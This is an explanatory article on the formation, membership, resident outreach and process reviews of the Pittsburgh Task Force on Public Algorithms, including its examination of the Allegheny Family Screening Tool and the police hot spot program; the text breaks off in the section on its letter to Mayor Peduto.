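# The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms: How It Was Formed and How It Worked

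## Why Pitt Cyber formed the task force and who sat on it

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms was a group of researchers, lawyers, community leaders and foundation staff. They studied how the City of Pittsburgh and the surrounding Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopt and oversee the computer systems that help officials make decisions about people. The University of Pittsburgh Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security (Pitt Cyber) convened and hosted the group, which started work in January 2020 and published its report in March 2022. The task force had no legal powers. It could hold meetings, question officials and make recommendations, but the city and county were free to ignore them.

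### What the task force meant by an algorithm

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms studied what its report calls "public algorithmic systems". The term covers any system, software or process that uses computation to aid or replace government decisions, judgments or policy implementation that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. It includes machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, as well as much simpler software.

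In the textbook sense, an algorithm is a sequence of steps for completing a task. The task force thought this too narrow, because those steps alone rarely decide a case. When someone reports suspected neglect to Allegheny County, for example, a formula turns government records into a risk score, but a county employee reads the score alongside the caller's account and usually makes the decision. Anyone who inspected only the formula would miss the choice of records, the employee's role, and the rule about when the employee must follow the score. The task force quoted a report in which the research group Upturn and the philanthropic Omidyar Network similarly described automated decisions as the product of a mixture of human judgment, ordinary software and statistical models. The task force took most of the wording of its own definition from the law professor Rashida Richardson, whom it credited.

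Read literally, the definition covers software that times traffic lights, and perhaps a spreadsheet that ranks grant applications. The task force conceded that the definition might cover more than it intended. It responded that the level of scrutiny should depend on risk, so that a system that affects a person's liberty gets far more scrutiny than one that manages traffic.

The word "public" excludes a private employer's hiring software, a social media feed and a health insurer's model from the definition. The definition still covers a private company's product when a government agency relies on it, which matters because agencies often buy such systems instead of building them.

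By 2019, public agencies in the region already used a good number of algorithms. Allegheny County's courts had used their own pretrial risk assessment since 2007 to help judges decide whom to hold before trial, and had added a second in 2016. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) had used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the child welfare model in the example above, since August 2016. The Pittsburgh police had been testing a predictive policing system, called the hot spot program, since 2017. The city also had software that managed traffic lights and a model that scored commercial properties for fire risk. Few rules required agencies to tell residents about any of these systems.

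### From a proposal in 2019 to a report in 2022

The idea for the task force came from Beth Schwanke, a human rights lawyer who became Pitt Cyber's executive director in 2017. According to Pitt Magazine, she took it to the institute's founding director, David Hickton, in 2019. Part of her inspiration came from the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble, whose 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* disputed the belief that search engines are neutral because code is only mathematics. Schwanke noticed that researchers had paid less attention to the same problem in government, where a skewed result can lead an investigator to visit someone's home.

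Hickton was the US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor, for western Pennsylvania from 2010 to 2016, and in that job he saw police use historical data by zip code to predict who would offend again. He explained the danger to two Tribune-Review reporters, Lindstrom and Davidson (2020), in *Pitt cyber institute starts task force to study big data tools*. A record of many arrests in one place may reflect years of heavy policing in a Black neighborhood more than it reflects crime. If the police then send officers there because of the record, they make more arrests, which make the next prediction seem even better supported. Hickton wanted someone to check the data and the systems, which few public agencies had done, but he did not conclude that governments should give up such tools.

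Two Pittsburgh philanthropies, The Heinz Endowments and the Hillman Foundation, funded the task force. Pitt Cyber (2020) announced it on 22 January 2020, with Hickton as chair. The announcement named only Heinz as a funder, but the final report thanks both. According to the announcement, the task force would study the predictive models in use, gather residents' views, and recommend best practices and practical guidelines for municipal algorithms. Hickton told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that the recommendations would not be binding (*Pitt task force will examine algorithms used in local government*, 2020).

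Pitt Cyber promised the full report for the summer of 2021, but it came out on 9 March 2022, about half a year after that summer ended. The local public radio station, WESA, covered it the same day in *Pitt task force calls for transparency, public input* (2022). The delay is not very surprising, since the pandemic arrived within weeks of the launch and, by the task force's own account, complicated its work with residents.

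### The example of New York City

New York City's task force on automated decision systems had ended badly only two months before Pittsburgh's was launched. StateScoop's *Pitt think tank to review ethics of algorithms in local governments* compared the two in the week of the launch, noting that the New York members had argued over what an algorithm was and had taken nearly a year to hold a public meeting.

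The problems with New York's task force began with how it was created. The fullest record comes from its critics. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) brought together advocates and researchers who had followed the process for two years. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of the systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this was impractical and a security risk. By December, negotiations had removed every disclosure requirement from the bill and left only a task force, whose members had to recommend rules for systems that no one was required to show them.

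Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members of New York City's task force in May 2018. All three chairs were city officials, and officials from the police, child welfare, education and other agencies were full members alongside the academics and advocates. The task force held its first public forum on 30 April 2019. At a council hearing earlier that month, the chairs admitted that the group still had no agreed definition of an automated decision system and had not reviewed any of the city's own systems, although members from outside government had asked repeatedly. The city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the members or the public.

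Richardson and her contributors were parties to this dispute. Their account was published by the AI Now Institute, whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker was one of the unhappy task force members. In an interview reported in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, Whittaker said that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information and that the final report "could have been written without a task force convened".

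The official account is much more positive, but it does not rebut the main complaints. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described agency briefings on procurement, privacy, administrative hearings and human rights enforcement, rather than on particular algorithms. It acknowledged that reaching consensus had sometimes meant choosing general recommendations over specific ones. The two sides differ more on outreach, though both accounts may well be true. The task force reported six community sessions across the five boroughs, while its critics complained that it never advertised its summer meetings on its own website.

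No one disputed that New York City's legal definition, which covered any computerized algorithm that an agency uses to make decisions or help make them, had caused difficulty. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force found it "difficult to work with" because it could include an unmanageable number of tools, some of them purely clerical. Pittsburgh's definition contains a phrase about machine learning and data processing that matches the New York law almost word for word, but it adds a test of consequences for people's rights, access and safety. The two task forces' practical solutions were more alike than their definitions. New York's members proposed that a central city office decide which systems deserved attention first, and Pittsburgh's relied on levels of risk.

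The Pittsburgh task force differed most in who was in charge. A university institute created it with foundation money and chose its members, without a law setting its questions or a mayor appointing its chair. It also planned to meet the public early. The New Pittsburgh Courier's *Pitt creates task force to eliminate bias in municipal algorithms* (2020) listed open meetings on 10 March in the Homewood neighborhood and 19 March in Beltzhoover, the first seven weeks after the announcement. The task force did meet residents in person that month, before the pandemic stopped such gatherings.

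Because the task force was independent of government, Pittsburgh and Allegheny County had no obligations to Pitt Cyber, whereas New York's law at least required the mayor to publish his task force's report within ten days of receiving it. Schwanke told Pitt Magazine that she was surprised by how many systems were already running in the region and by how hard it was to find out about them.

Several people brought their knowledge of New York's task force to Pittsburgh's. Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania and Ángel Díaz, then at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, had contributed to the critics' account before they joined the Pittsburgh task force. Christopher Deluzio, Pitt Cyber's policy director and also a member, had endorsed that account. Richardson and Whittaker presented at the Pittsburgh task force's meetings, and Vincent Southerland, another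 former New York member, commented on its draft report.

### The members

Schwanke said that Pitt Cyber wanted a range of views on the task force and got one, and that the members worked through their disagreements and reached a compromise. The final list has 21 names, which fall roughly into the following groups.

| Background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pittsburgh | 9 | David Hickton, Beth Schwanke and Christopher Deluzio (Pitt Cyber); Rachel Berger (pediatrics); Rosta Farzan and Yu-Ru Lin (computing); Sara Goodkind (social work); David Harris (law); Mark Nordenberg (chancellor emeritus) |
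| Other universities | 4 | Alexandra Chouldechova (Carnegie Mellon, statistics and public policy); David Danks (University of California, San Diego, data science and philosophy); Ángel Díaz (University of California, Los Angeles, law); Ellen Goodman (Rutgers, law) |
| Community and advocacy groups | 4 | Esther Bush (formerly Urban League of Greater Pittsburgh); Sharon McDaniel (A Second Chance); Michael Skirpan (Community Forge); Nyssa Taylor (ACLU of Pennsylvania) |
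| Foundations | 2 | Michelle McMurray (Pittsburgh Foundation); Frederick Thieman (Buhl Foundation) |
| Business | 2 | Courtney Ehrlichman (the Ehrlichman Group); LaTrenda Sherrill (Common Cause Consultants) |

Some of these people would fit in two rows. Berger ran the child advocacy center at the city's children's hospital, and Skirpan also taught at Carnegie Mellon. Either way, the University of Pittsburgh supplied the most members, including three from Pitt Cyber. Sherrill's consulting firm supported the project, and she led its outreach to residents. Neither of the foundation members came from the two foundations that funded the project.

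The members were professionals, most of them senior. Bush and Taylor came from organizations that speak for people affected by policing and public services, but no member was listed as a parent or defendant whom one of these systems had scored. The task force sought that perspective at its public meetings.

Press reports at the launch gave the number of members as 22. The most likely explanation for the difference is John Wallace, a colleague of Goodkind's. A notice from the University of Pittsburgh School of Social Work named both as members, but by 2022 the task force listed Wallace only among the people it thanked for advice. An undated Pitt Cyber web page, *Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms and Advisory Members*, lists 20 names and leaves out Deluzio.

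One passage of the final report calls both Goodman and Robert Brauneis, a law professor who had written with Goodman on algorithms in government, members of the task force. This looks like an editing slip, because an earlier passage cites both scholars but identifies only Goodman as a member, and Brauneis is not on the membership list or the web page.

### The government advisory panel and the question of independence

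Officials took part through a separate seven-member government advisory panel. Four came from Allegheny County: Erin Dalton, the director of DHS; Laura Meixell, a data architect in the same department; Joanne Foerster, the county's director of performance and analytics; and T. Matthew Dugan, the chief public defender. The other three worked for the city: Chris Belasco, who managed data services; Heath Johnson, who managed crime analysis for the police; and Shatara Murphy, who handled community affairs for the public safety department. Two earlier panelists, Nick Hall and James O'Toole, had left by the time of the report.

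The panelists served only as advisers. Neither they nor their offices signed the report, so it is not a commitment by the city or the county. The task force's members did sign, but in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their organizations, which include the ACLU of Pennsylvania for Taylor and Carnegie Mellon for Chouldechova.

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms called itself an independent body because of this structure. However, one sentence in a short news item from the School of Social Work credits the county and the city, along with Pitt Cyber, with creating the task force. This conflicts with both the launch announcement and Schwanke's account of the origin. The writer probably confused the advisory panel with the founders.

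Personal ties matter more than the wording of a notice, and most of them were to DHS. Chouldechova had worked with the AFST's developers, a team from Auckland University of Technology, on studies of the tool's deployment and validation. Berger worked at the hospital whose records DHS had used to test whether the tool's scores matched real injuries. Another member had sat on the committee that chose the Auckland team for the contract. Dalton, who sat on the panel, had led the county's work on the AFST. Hickton, the chair, had also made up his mind early about part of the question. In the week of the launch, before the group had met, he told StateScoop that the department's "leadership in that area is outstanding".

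The task force later held up DHS, which had a seat on the panel, as the local example to follow. That seat is weaker evidence of favoritism than it may seem. The members praised the department's openness, citing its public meetings and the outside reviews it had commissioned and published, and anyone can check whether those exist. They did not certify that the AFST's scores were accurate or fair, because they had decided not to audit any system. The police also had a seat, yet in June 2020 the task force urged the mayor to keep the hot spot program suspended.

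The report's account of the vendor selection is harder to defend. In describing how DHS chose the AFST's developers, the task force quoted the member who had been on the selection committee. She said that she had tried to put race, bias and the department's history at the center of the choice, and that the early attention to bias had been critically important. The report disclosed that she was a member but did not name her. In effect, the task force had one of its own members vouch for a process she had taken part in. The report also disclosed Chouldechova's involvement by name, but in an endnote rather than beside her entry in the membership list.

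Such ties would have been hard to avoid altogether, because few people anywhere had studied a working child welfare model closely, and one of them taught in Pittsburgh. The officials would also have been hard to leave out. New York's outside members had spent more than a year asking for details of their city's systems without getting them, while in Pittsburgh the people who ran the systems were available to explain them. Johnson gave a presentation on crime analysis, and the task force learned from the police which kinds of data the hot spot program left out, when the city's websites had nothing on the program. Dugan brought a different sort of knowledge, since pretrial risk scores can help keep a public defender's clients in jail. The officials also expected to benefit. Dalton told Lindstrom and Davidson that she saw the task force as "an enabler of our work", and she suggested to the Pittsburgh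 Post-Gazette that it might set protocols for agencies or propose a way for citizens to complain.

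## How the task force consulted residents

Officials on the advisory panel could explain what the systems did, but the task force relied on outreach led by LaTrenda Sherrill, a former deputy chief for education in the mayor's office, to learn what residents thought of them. When Pitt Cyber launched the project, Sherrill said that hearing from people affected by the tools would let the task force address residents' own priorities. Ángel Díaz wanted more sustained engagement. He said in WITF's *New task force to address bias in Allegheny County's automatic decision-making tools* (2020) that residents would need "a lot of opportunities" to learn how agencies used the systems and to raise concerns.

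### Two meetings in Homewood, then online events

The task force planned four in-person meetings for the spring of 2020 and held two, both in Homewood, a mostly Black neighborhood in the east of the city. It invited more than 100 leaders of local organizations to the first, at the University of Pittsburgh's Community Engagement Center, and advertised the second to the general public on social media. The task force counted 47 participants across the two meetings and said Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order prevented the other two.

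The public meeting took place on 10 March 2020, almost certainly at the Homewood-Brushton YMCA. A Pittsburgh Post-Gazette article written a week later, republished as Government Technology's *Task Force Examines Whether Local Gov Algorithms Can Be Fair*, gives that location, as did advance announcements from WITF and the university (@Pitt's *Public Algorithms Task Force Hosts March 10 Meeting*). The New Pittsburgh Courier's announcement directed readers to the Carnegie Library's Homewood branch instead.

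The same article reported that several dozen people attended the YMCA session. If that count excluded task force members and staff, most of the 47 participants were at the YMCA, and few of the invited leaders can have come to the other session. But the count may have included them. By the time the article appeared, the task force had postponed its next meeting, with the Beltzhoover Consensus Group, but residents could still send comments online.

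The rest of the documented outreach that year was virtual. On 29 July the task force contributed a workshop to the Pitt Diversity Forum, a university event, and just over 100 people took part. The invitation, Pitt Cyber's *Equity and Justice in Government Algorithms Workshop* (2020), promised reasons for both concern and optimism and warned of a "next era of Jim Crow" driven by data. Christopher Deluzio moderated a panel of Sherrill, Michelle McMurray, Erin Dalton of DHS and Richard Purcell, an English professor at Carnegie Mellon. Purcell was the only one of the five with no role in the task force. The audience included university officials and people from outside Pennsylvania, so the workshop was not really a meeting of county residents.

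The task force was also a guest on "What Black Pittsburgh Needs to Know about COVID-19", a weekly town hall series on Facebook Live. Pittsburgh Magazine's *1Hood Media Hosts Virtual Town Hall to Discuss Impact of Virus* described the organizer, 1Hood Media, as an arts activist organization. The episode drew more than 18,000 views. Then, on 15 September, the task force presented at a neighborhood group's monthly online meeting. According to Lawrenceville United's *September Community Happenings meeting*, the agenda also included pandemic resources and the city's planning process. Ten people joined the meeting, and about 20 more watched on Facebook Live.

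The 18,000 views are by far the largest of these numbers and probably the least informative. A view count does not show how long anyone watched or whether the viewer lived in the county, and these viewers had chosen a program about the pandemic. Viewers can type comments during a live broadcast, but the task force did not report how many did. About 160 people took part in the Homewood meetings, the university workshop and the Lawrenceville meeting, and some may have done little more than listen.

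There may have been a few others. Pitt Cyber's undated list of events, *Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms Media*, includes a November meeting of the Homewood Collaborative that is not in the task force's own account.

### What happened at a session

Each meeting began with an overview of the task force, and then the presenters asked everyone to define "algorithm". People answered anonymously through Menti, an online polling tool, so nobody had to risk giving a wrong answer in public. At first, most connected the word with advanced mathematics or science. The presenters then explained what algorithms are, how they work and how they are used in real decisions. Pitt Cyber's *Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms Community Resources*, a web page for the same general audience, compares an algorithm to a recipe.

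The discussion then turned to particular tools used by the police, DHS and the county courts. At the YMCA these were the hot spot program, the AFST and the pretrial risk scores. The set questions included what reassured people about the government's use of algorithms, what they felt confident about, what made them hesitate, and what seemed promising or needed refinement. Finally, the presenters asked broader questions about how agencies should consult communities about a new algorithm, how governments should deploy and oversee such tools, and how algorithms had played a part in people's own lives.

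The explanation residents heard before these questions is more likely to have biased their answers than the questions themselves, which left plenty of room for praise. Many people arrived with only a vague idea of what an algorithm was, then learned about it from a group whose stated purpose was to prevent bias. Deluzio told the YMCA audience that the task force was "worried about locking in and perpetuating inequality and bias". Some of the worry residents later expressed may have come from the presentation, although any consultation on an unfamiliar subject has this problem.

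### What residents said

Sherrill summarized the feedback in an appendix to the task force's report. Residents thought that governments could use algorithms to find gaps in services and to direct training and other support to the places that needed it, but they complained that agencies mostly used them to look for problems. One person asked, "Where are the models for seeing our strengths?" and suggested predicting children's health from housing and air quality and using the results to choose sites for affordable housing.

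Participants opposed any government use of algorithms for predictive policing, largely because of the same preference for help over punishment. They feared that officers would reach a hot spot already expecting crime, and that some neighborhoods would end up with far too many patrols. They argued that the government should instead send resources to places where a model showed a lot of crime. Sherrill adds in the summary that this type of algorithm "optimizes arrests". That describes Pittsburgh's program poorly, since it forecast crime from crime reports and emergency calls and, according to the police, did not use arrests as data. The concern about heavier patrols would still apply to a program that didn't use arrest data.

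Participants had more mixed views of the courts' pretrial tool. They accepted that a standard assessment could reduce bias in subjective decisions and give police and prosecutors less influence over bail. But they considered the items about age, employment and place of residence discriminatory, and complained that the tool ignored why someone had missed a court date and anything in the defendant's favor.

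Residents wanted agencies to consult them when a problem first arose, before anyone had chosen an algorithm to solve it. They asked for public hearings, an independent board of experts to review the tools, and monthly reports on successes, failures and corrections. They also wanted people with experience of the child welfare or court systems to help design whatever came next.

Participants asked repeatedly who built the tools, who controlled them and what agencies did with the results. "When the algorithms go wrong, who is at fault?" one asked. Even the leaders of local organizations were surprised at how many systems were already running. The task force treated DHS as the local model of openness, but participants singled out the department's AFST as a tool that needed more transparency. They wanted officials to explain what specific problem it solved and to assure the public that its data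 were accurate. The department's public meetings and published reviews had evidently not reached or satisfied everyone.

Government Technology's article covers only one meeting, at the YMCA, but its reporter had no part in the project, and the account fits Sherrill's summary well. Most of the discussion concerned policing and bail, and the crowd generally doubted that officials could apply the tools without bias. Several people objected that a person might never learn that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them. Tim Stevens, who chaired the Black Political Empowerment Project, said he distrusted the whole idea because the police already treated Black youths more harshly than white ones.

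The summary has serious limits as a record of public opinion. Sherrill gave no counts and did not separate the sessions, so a reader cannot tell whether a point came from one person or thirty, or from a Homewood resident or a university official. Sherrill also shifted from "stakeholders" to "the community", although the participants were about 160 self-selected people in a county of more than a million. Meetings of this size can bring up useful objections and ideas that officials have missed, even if only one person raises them, but they can't show how common a view is.

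It is also unclear how many participants had personal experience with the tools. Choosing Homewood made sense because the task force especially wanted to hear from communities that algorithms were most likely to affect. The presenters asked about people's own lives, but Sherrill's summary contains no account from a parent DHS had investigated or a defendant the courts had scored.

### Ten more sessions in an uncertain year

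A separate web page, Pitt Cyber's *Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms Community Meetings*, lists ten further sessions between 10 March and 26 April, one marked as postponed. The hosts include Friendship Village of South Hills and neighborhood groups in Knoxville, Sheraden and Observatory Hill. According to the page, the task force held community sessions in 2020 and 2021, but the ten listings don't include a year.

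The ten dates fit 2022 best. That year they all fell between Monday and Thursday, when community groups are much more likely to meet, whereas in 2021 three were Sundays, one of them Easter. The dates are very unlikely to be from 2020, because the 10 March session started at 7 pm, while the public meeting in Homewood was scheduled to run until 7:30 that evening, and the April dates fall after the task force had stopped meeting in person.

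Other evidence also points to 2022. The task force left all ten sessions out of its published account of the outreach, which would be strange if they had taken place a year earlier. The section on the task force in Pitt Cyber's *2021 Year in Review* (2021) mentions no community sessions, whereas Pitt Cyber's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) includes an undated photograph of one. The host groups' notices are less helpful. The list places the task force at the Oakland Planning and Development Corporation at 5 pm on 4 April, and OPDC's *Development Activities Meeting* (2022) announces a city planning meeting for 5:30 that day. The notice does not mention the task force, but the task force could have given a short presentation beforehand.

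If 2022 is correct, the first of these sessions took place the day after the report came out, so none of them could have influenced it. The Beltzhoover group, whose 2020 meeting was canceled because of the pandemic, would then have had its visit two years late.

### The survey of county residents

A survey in the spring of 2021 reached far more people than the meetings had. Three members of the task force worked on it with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh's survey center. Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues (2023) report in *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* that they emailed 7,982 county residents on 15 April and that 1,566 had completed the online questionnaire by 4 May, a response rate of 19.6%. Everyone invited belonged to a registry of people who had agreed to hear about future university studies.

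The researchers weighted the answers using a method called raking, which adjusts how much each respondent counts until the sample matches census figures for the county's adults on age, gender, ethnicity, education and income. If graduates are overrepresented, for instance, each graduate's answers count for less.

Weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have measured. Someone who volunteers for university studies and then opens an email about algorithms may be more interested in the subject than a neighbor of the same age, race and income. About a fifth of the registry's members received no invitation because they had no email address on file. These members tended to be older, African American and less educated. Lin and colleagues were right not to give a margin of error, because that calculation assumes a random sample.

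Only 8% of respondents said they knew of an algorithm that the city or county used to help make decisions, and another 25% were unsure. But when the researchers showed people a list of local tools and asked which they had heard of, 52% chose smart traffic lights and 29% chose predictive policing. Only 34% recognized nothing on the list.

Both results can be true, because the questions measured different things. To answer yes to the first, a person had to understand the word "algorithm", connect it with local government and remember an example. With the list, they mainly had to recognize a tool. Many people may have heard of smart traffic lights without thinking of them as an algorithm or knowing who ran them. The list probably overstates knowledge, since some people will claim to recognize a plausible name, and it included tools that were in development or no longer in use. The 8% figure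 is therefore good evidence that few residents thought of their government as using algorithms, but it does not show that 92% had never heard of any of the tools.

On a third question, some 56% said public algorithms had at least some impact on their lives, which was also surprising. Lin and colleagues treated this as awareness of the impact, but the wording presupposed that such algorithms existed. Respondents had only to say how much the algorithms mattered, and many were probably guessing.

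Support for government use of algorithms varied greatly by sector. While 71% of respondents approved of it in transportation and 55% in public health, only 37% approved in each of criminal justice and social services. The other 63% were not necessarily opposed, because some may have had no firm opinion.

The most common concern was transparency, at 73%. Lack of public involvement and access to data by outside parties followed at 65% each. These percentages may be somewhat high, because the researchers asked people to agree or disagree with prewritten statements, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. More than half of respondents also said there was not enough transparency and accountability in either government's use of algorithms. Few respondents said they knew of a public algorithm, so many of these answers may reflect a general opinion of government.

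Non-white respondents were 1.87 times more likely than white respondents to know of public algorithms and were also more likely to oppose them. The table shows the share who strongly disagreed that governments should use algorithms in each of three sectors. The figures for non-white respondents are ranges across groups.

| Sector | White respondents | Non-white respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Public housing | 4% | 11–15% |
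| Social services | 6% | 11–13% |
| Criminal justice | 7% | 17–21% |

The survey was published in January 2023, ten months after the task force's report, so the report's first readers could not compare the survey's results with the themes from the meetings. The task force members who worked on the survey may well have known its results while they were drafting the report.

On the whole, the survey supports what residents had said about transparency and public involvement. It also suggests that the distrust of police and court tools voiced in Homewood extended beyond the people who came, though it was probably stronger there than in the county as a whole. Even among non-white respondents, at most about a fifth strongly opposed algorithms in criminal justice. But the survey questions covered whole sectors, so the results don't show how many residents shared the participants' specific objection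 to predictive policing. Bias, which dominated the discussion at the YMCA, was not among respondents' top three concerns.

The survey results are less consistent with the residents' preference for help over punishment. If that preference were widespread, social services might have received more approval than criminal justice, but the two received equal approval, possibly because social services include child welfare, where an investigation can end with the county removing a child from home. A respondent could favor an algorithm that finds housing for a family and oppose one that helps decide whether to investigate that family, but the survey did not include separate questions about the two.

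## How the task force examined city and county algorithms

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms studied how city and county agencies adopt algorithms, what they tell the public, and whether they ask outsiders to review the systems. It did not test whether officials could use algorithms without bias, which residents in Homewood had doubted. The task force wrote that it "did not endeavor to audit or scrutinize the workings of any specific system" and that it was not evaluating individual agencies.

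### A review of process

When the task force launched, StateScoop reported that it would spend a year considering whether the algorithms behind local policing and housing policies were "inherently biased". But Schwanke later told Pitt Magazine that the goal was not an "algorithmic audit", and that she wanted to look at the algorithms' whole life cycle, from development to use.

The task force said it studied process because doing so would inform its recommendations. An audit would also have been difficult. Testing the AFST would have required confidential records about families, which the task force had no power to demand. In March 2021, one of the hot spot program's researchers offered the task force data from a field experiment but said the police had not yet given permission to share the historical data used to make the predictions.

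Much of the task force's evidence came from people who ran or built the systems. Presenters included the director of the county's pretrial services, an official from the city's technology department, the police crime analyst Heath Johnson, and Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who led the AFST's development. The members also heard from outside experts, including Cathy O'Neil and two colleagues from ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms. They read published documents and invited public comments. Their account of the AFST relies almost entirely on documents from DHS and reviews that DHS commissioned.

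The task force examined the AFST and the hot spot program in detail. It also listed other systems, including county tools for allocating housing to homeless people and offering help to families with infants, a juvenile detention assessment, gunshot detectors, a project to locate lead pipes, and school data systems that flagged struggling students and evaluated teachers.

### The comparison with human decisions

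The task force proposed a two-part test for any government considering an algorithm. Officials should compare the system with the human process it would replace or assist, and then weigh the expected benefits against possible harms, taking into account any steps that would reduce those harms. An algorithm that makes many mistakes may still be worth using if officials made more without it. The task force wanted governments to weigh the benefits and harms in public, with residents taking part.

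This is a sensible test, but it requires measuring both the algorithm and the people. The task force left those measurements to the agencies and did not reach its own verdict on either case study.

The task force mostly used examples from other places to illustrate possible harms. In one, a health care algorithm used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool could have a similar problem, because it also predicts something other than what the county's Department of Human Services ultimately cares about, but the task force did not draw this comparison.

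### The child welfare tool

Pennsylvania law lets the county decide whether to investigate certain reports about children, including many reports of neglect. Call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The AFST gives them a score from 1 to 20 for each report.

The AFST calculates its score from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records in the county's Data Warehouse, a database that combines information from many public services. Its developers built the original model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 pieces of information available for each. The model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would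 report the child again, but DHS dropped that prediction because a new report does not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect.

Only call screeners and their supervisors see the score. Because investigators and courts do not see it, it can affect whether an investigation starts but does not directly influence what happens afterward. The task force quoted a county description in which the highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but Chouldechova and colleagues had found in 2018 that supervisors overrode the requirement in about a quarter of these cases.

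DHS's 2024 review describes the same mechanism as a default. If the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the software selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it selects no investigation. In these cases, the screener sees a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label instead of a number. Supervisors regularly override the default.

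To compare screeners with the algorithm, the task force quoted DHS's own analysis, which found that before the AFST, screeners had declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and had sent 48% of the lowest-risk cases for investigation. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because DHS appears to have used the model to decide which cases were high-risk. If so, they mainly show how often screeners disagreed with the model. Screeners may have been wrong in some of those cases, but in others the caller may have told them something important that was not in the records.

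Hospital data provide a better check because they come from outside the child welfare system. Researchers found that children with higher scores were more likely to visit the children's hospital for injuries, including injuries from abuse. But the tool is far from precise. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool in another county, cites a 2019 DHS report that found an AUC of 0.72 for the AFST. This means that if we randomly picked one child whom a judge later removed and one whom no judge removed, the model would give the first child the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

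DHS impressed the task force most with its openness. It held three early meetings for outside stakeholders and funders, followed by three open community meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. It also published a list of the data fields in the model and commissioned three kinds of third-party review:

- **Ethical review.** Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that the tool was ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.
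- **Process review.** Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, studied how DHS introduced the tool and how it changed the screeners' work.
- **Impact evaluation.** Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University studied its effects on decisions, workload and racial disparities.

The ethical review was slightly less independent than the task force's account implies. One reviewer worked at the University of Auckland, and DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists a researcher from the same university, Irene de Haan, on the development team, so he was assessing a colleague's work. That doesn't make his conclusion wrong, and DHS published the analysis so anyone can check it.

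Goldhaber-Fiebert's results were mostly favorable. Screeners identified more children who needed further help, and DHS opened cases for Black and white children at more similar rates than before. According to DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the overall rate of investigations did not increase. But children whom screeners chose not to investigate were no less likely than before to be reported again. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, so other changes during the same period may explain some of the results.

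### The police hot spot program

The task force found none of this openness in the hot spot program. It knew of no external review and found no effort to consult or inform residents before the program began. Speaking later to PublicSource, Schwanke described the contrast as "an agency-by-agency approach".

The program's developers give the most detailed account of it in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020). They compared ten forecasting methods using 206,150 crime reports and about a million 911 calls from 2011 to 2016, and chose two. To find "chronic" hot spots, they averaged each location's serious violent crimes over the previous 12 months. To find "temporary" ones, they used a small neural network, a model that learns patterns from past data, to predict short flare-ups. They forecast serious violent crime because reports of it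 depend less on where officers patrol than reports of drug offenses do. This reduces the risk of the self-reinforcing predictions that Hickton had warned about.

Each week the police received six hot spots in each of the city's six zones, three chronic and three temporary. Each hot spot was a square with 500-foot sides, an area of 250,000 square feet, or nearly six acres. The task force repeated a news outlet's incorrect description of a hot spot as "500 sq. ft.", about the size of a two-car garage. Together, the 36 hot spots covered about 0.5% of the city.

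The field experiment ran for a year from November 2017. Fitzpatrick and his colleagues split each police zone in half and randomly chose which half would get extra patrols first. The halves then swapped every week. The researchers also used the models to identify hot spots in the other half, but did not give those locations to the police. This was a good design because each half served in turn as a comparison for the other.

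The reported 25.3% fall in serious violent crime is accurate, but it represents a difference of 24 crimes, with 71 in the patrolled hot spots and 95 in the others. That difference equals 1.6% of the city's serious violent crime that year. Only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect. The researchers found no evidence that crime had moved elsewhere, and officers made four arrests during or soon after more than 24,000 patrols. But arrests are an incomplete measure of harm, and the researchers called for further study of how the patrols affected relations with residents.

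In an earlier statement, quoted in Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* and dated June 2020, Carnegie Mellon's Metro21 institute said that serious violent crime had fallen by 34% in the hot spots. The task force used the paper's lower figure.

Several members of the task force found the early results compelling and thought the program was probably better than the human decisions it supplemented. The experiment showed that extra patrols reduced violence in the hot spots, but it did not test whether officers would have chosen worse places, because the models had chosen the hot spots in both halves of each zone. The chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24 fewer crimes, and an analyst could have found those spots by counting past crimes in a spreadsheet.

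### The letters between the task force and Mayor Peduto

On 16 June 2020 the task force wrote to Mayor Bill Peduto, urging him to keep the program suspended and objecting to the lack of public information and consultation. The program had been paused since December 2019, around the time funding for the partnership with Carnegie Mellon ended, so the letter did not stop any patrols.

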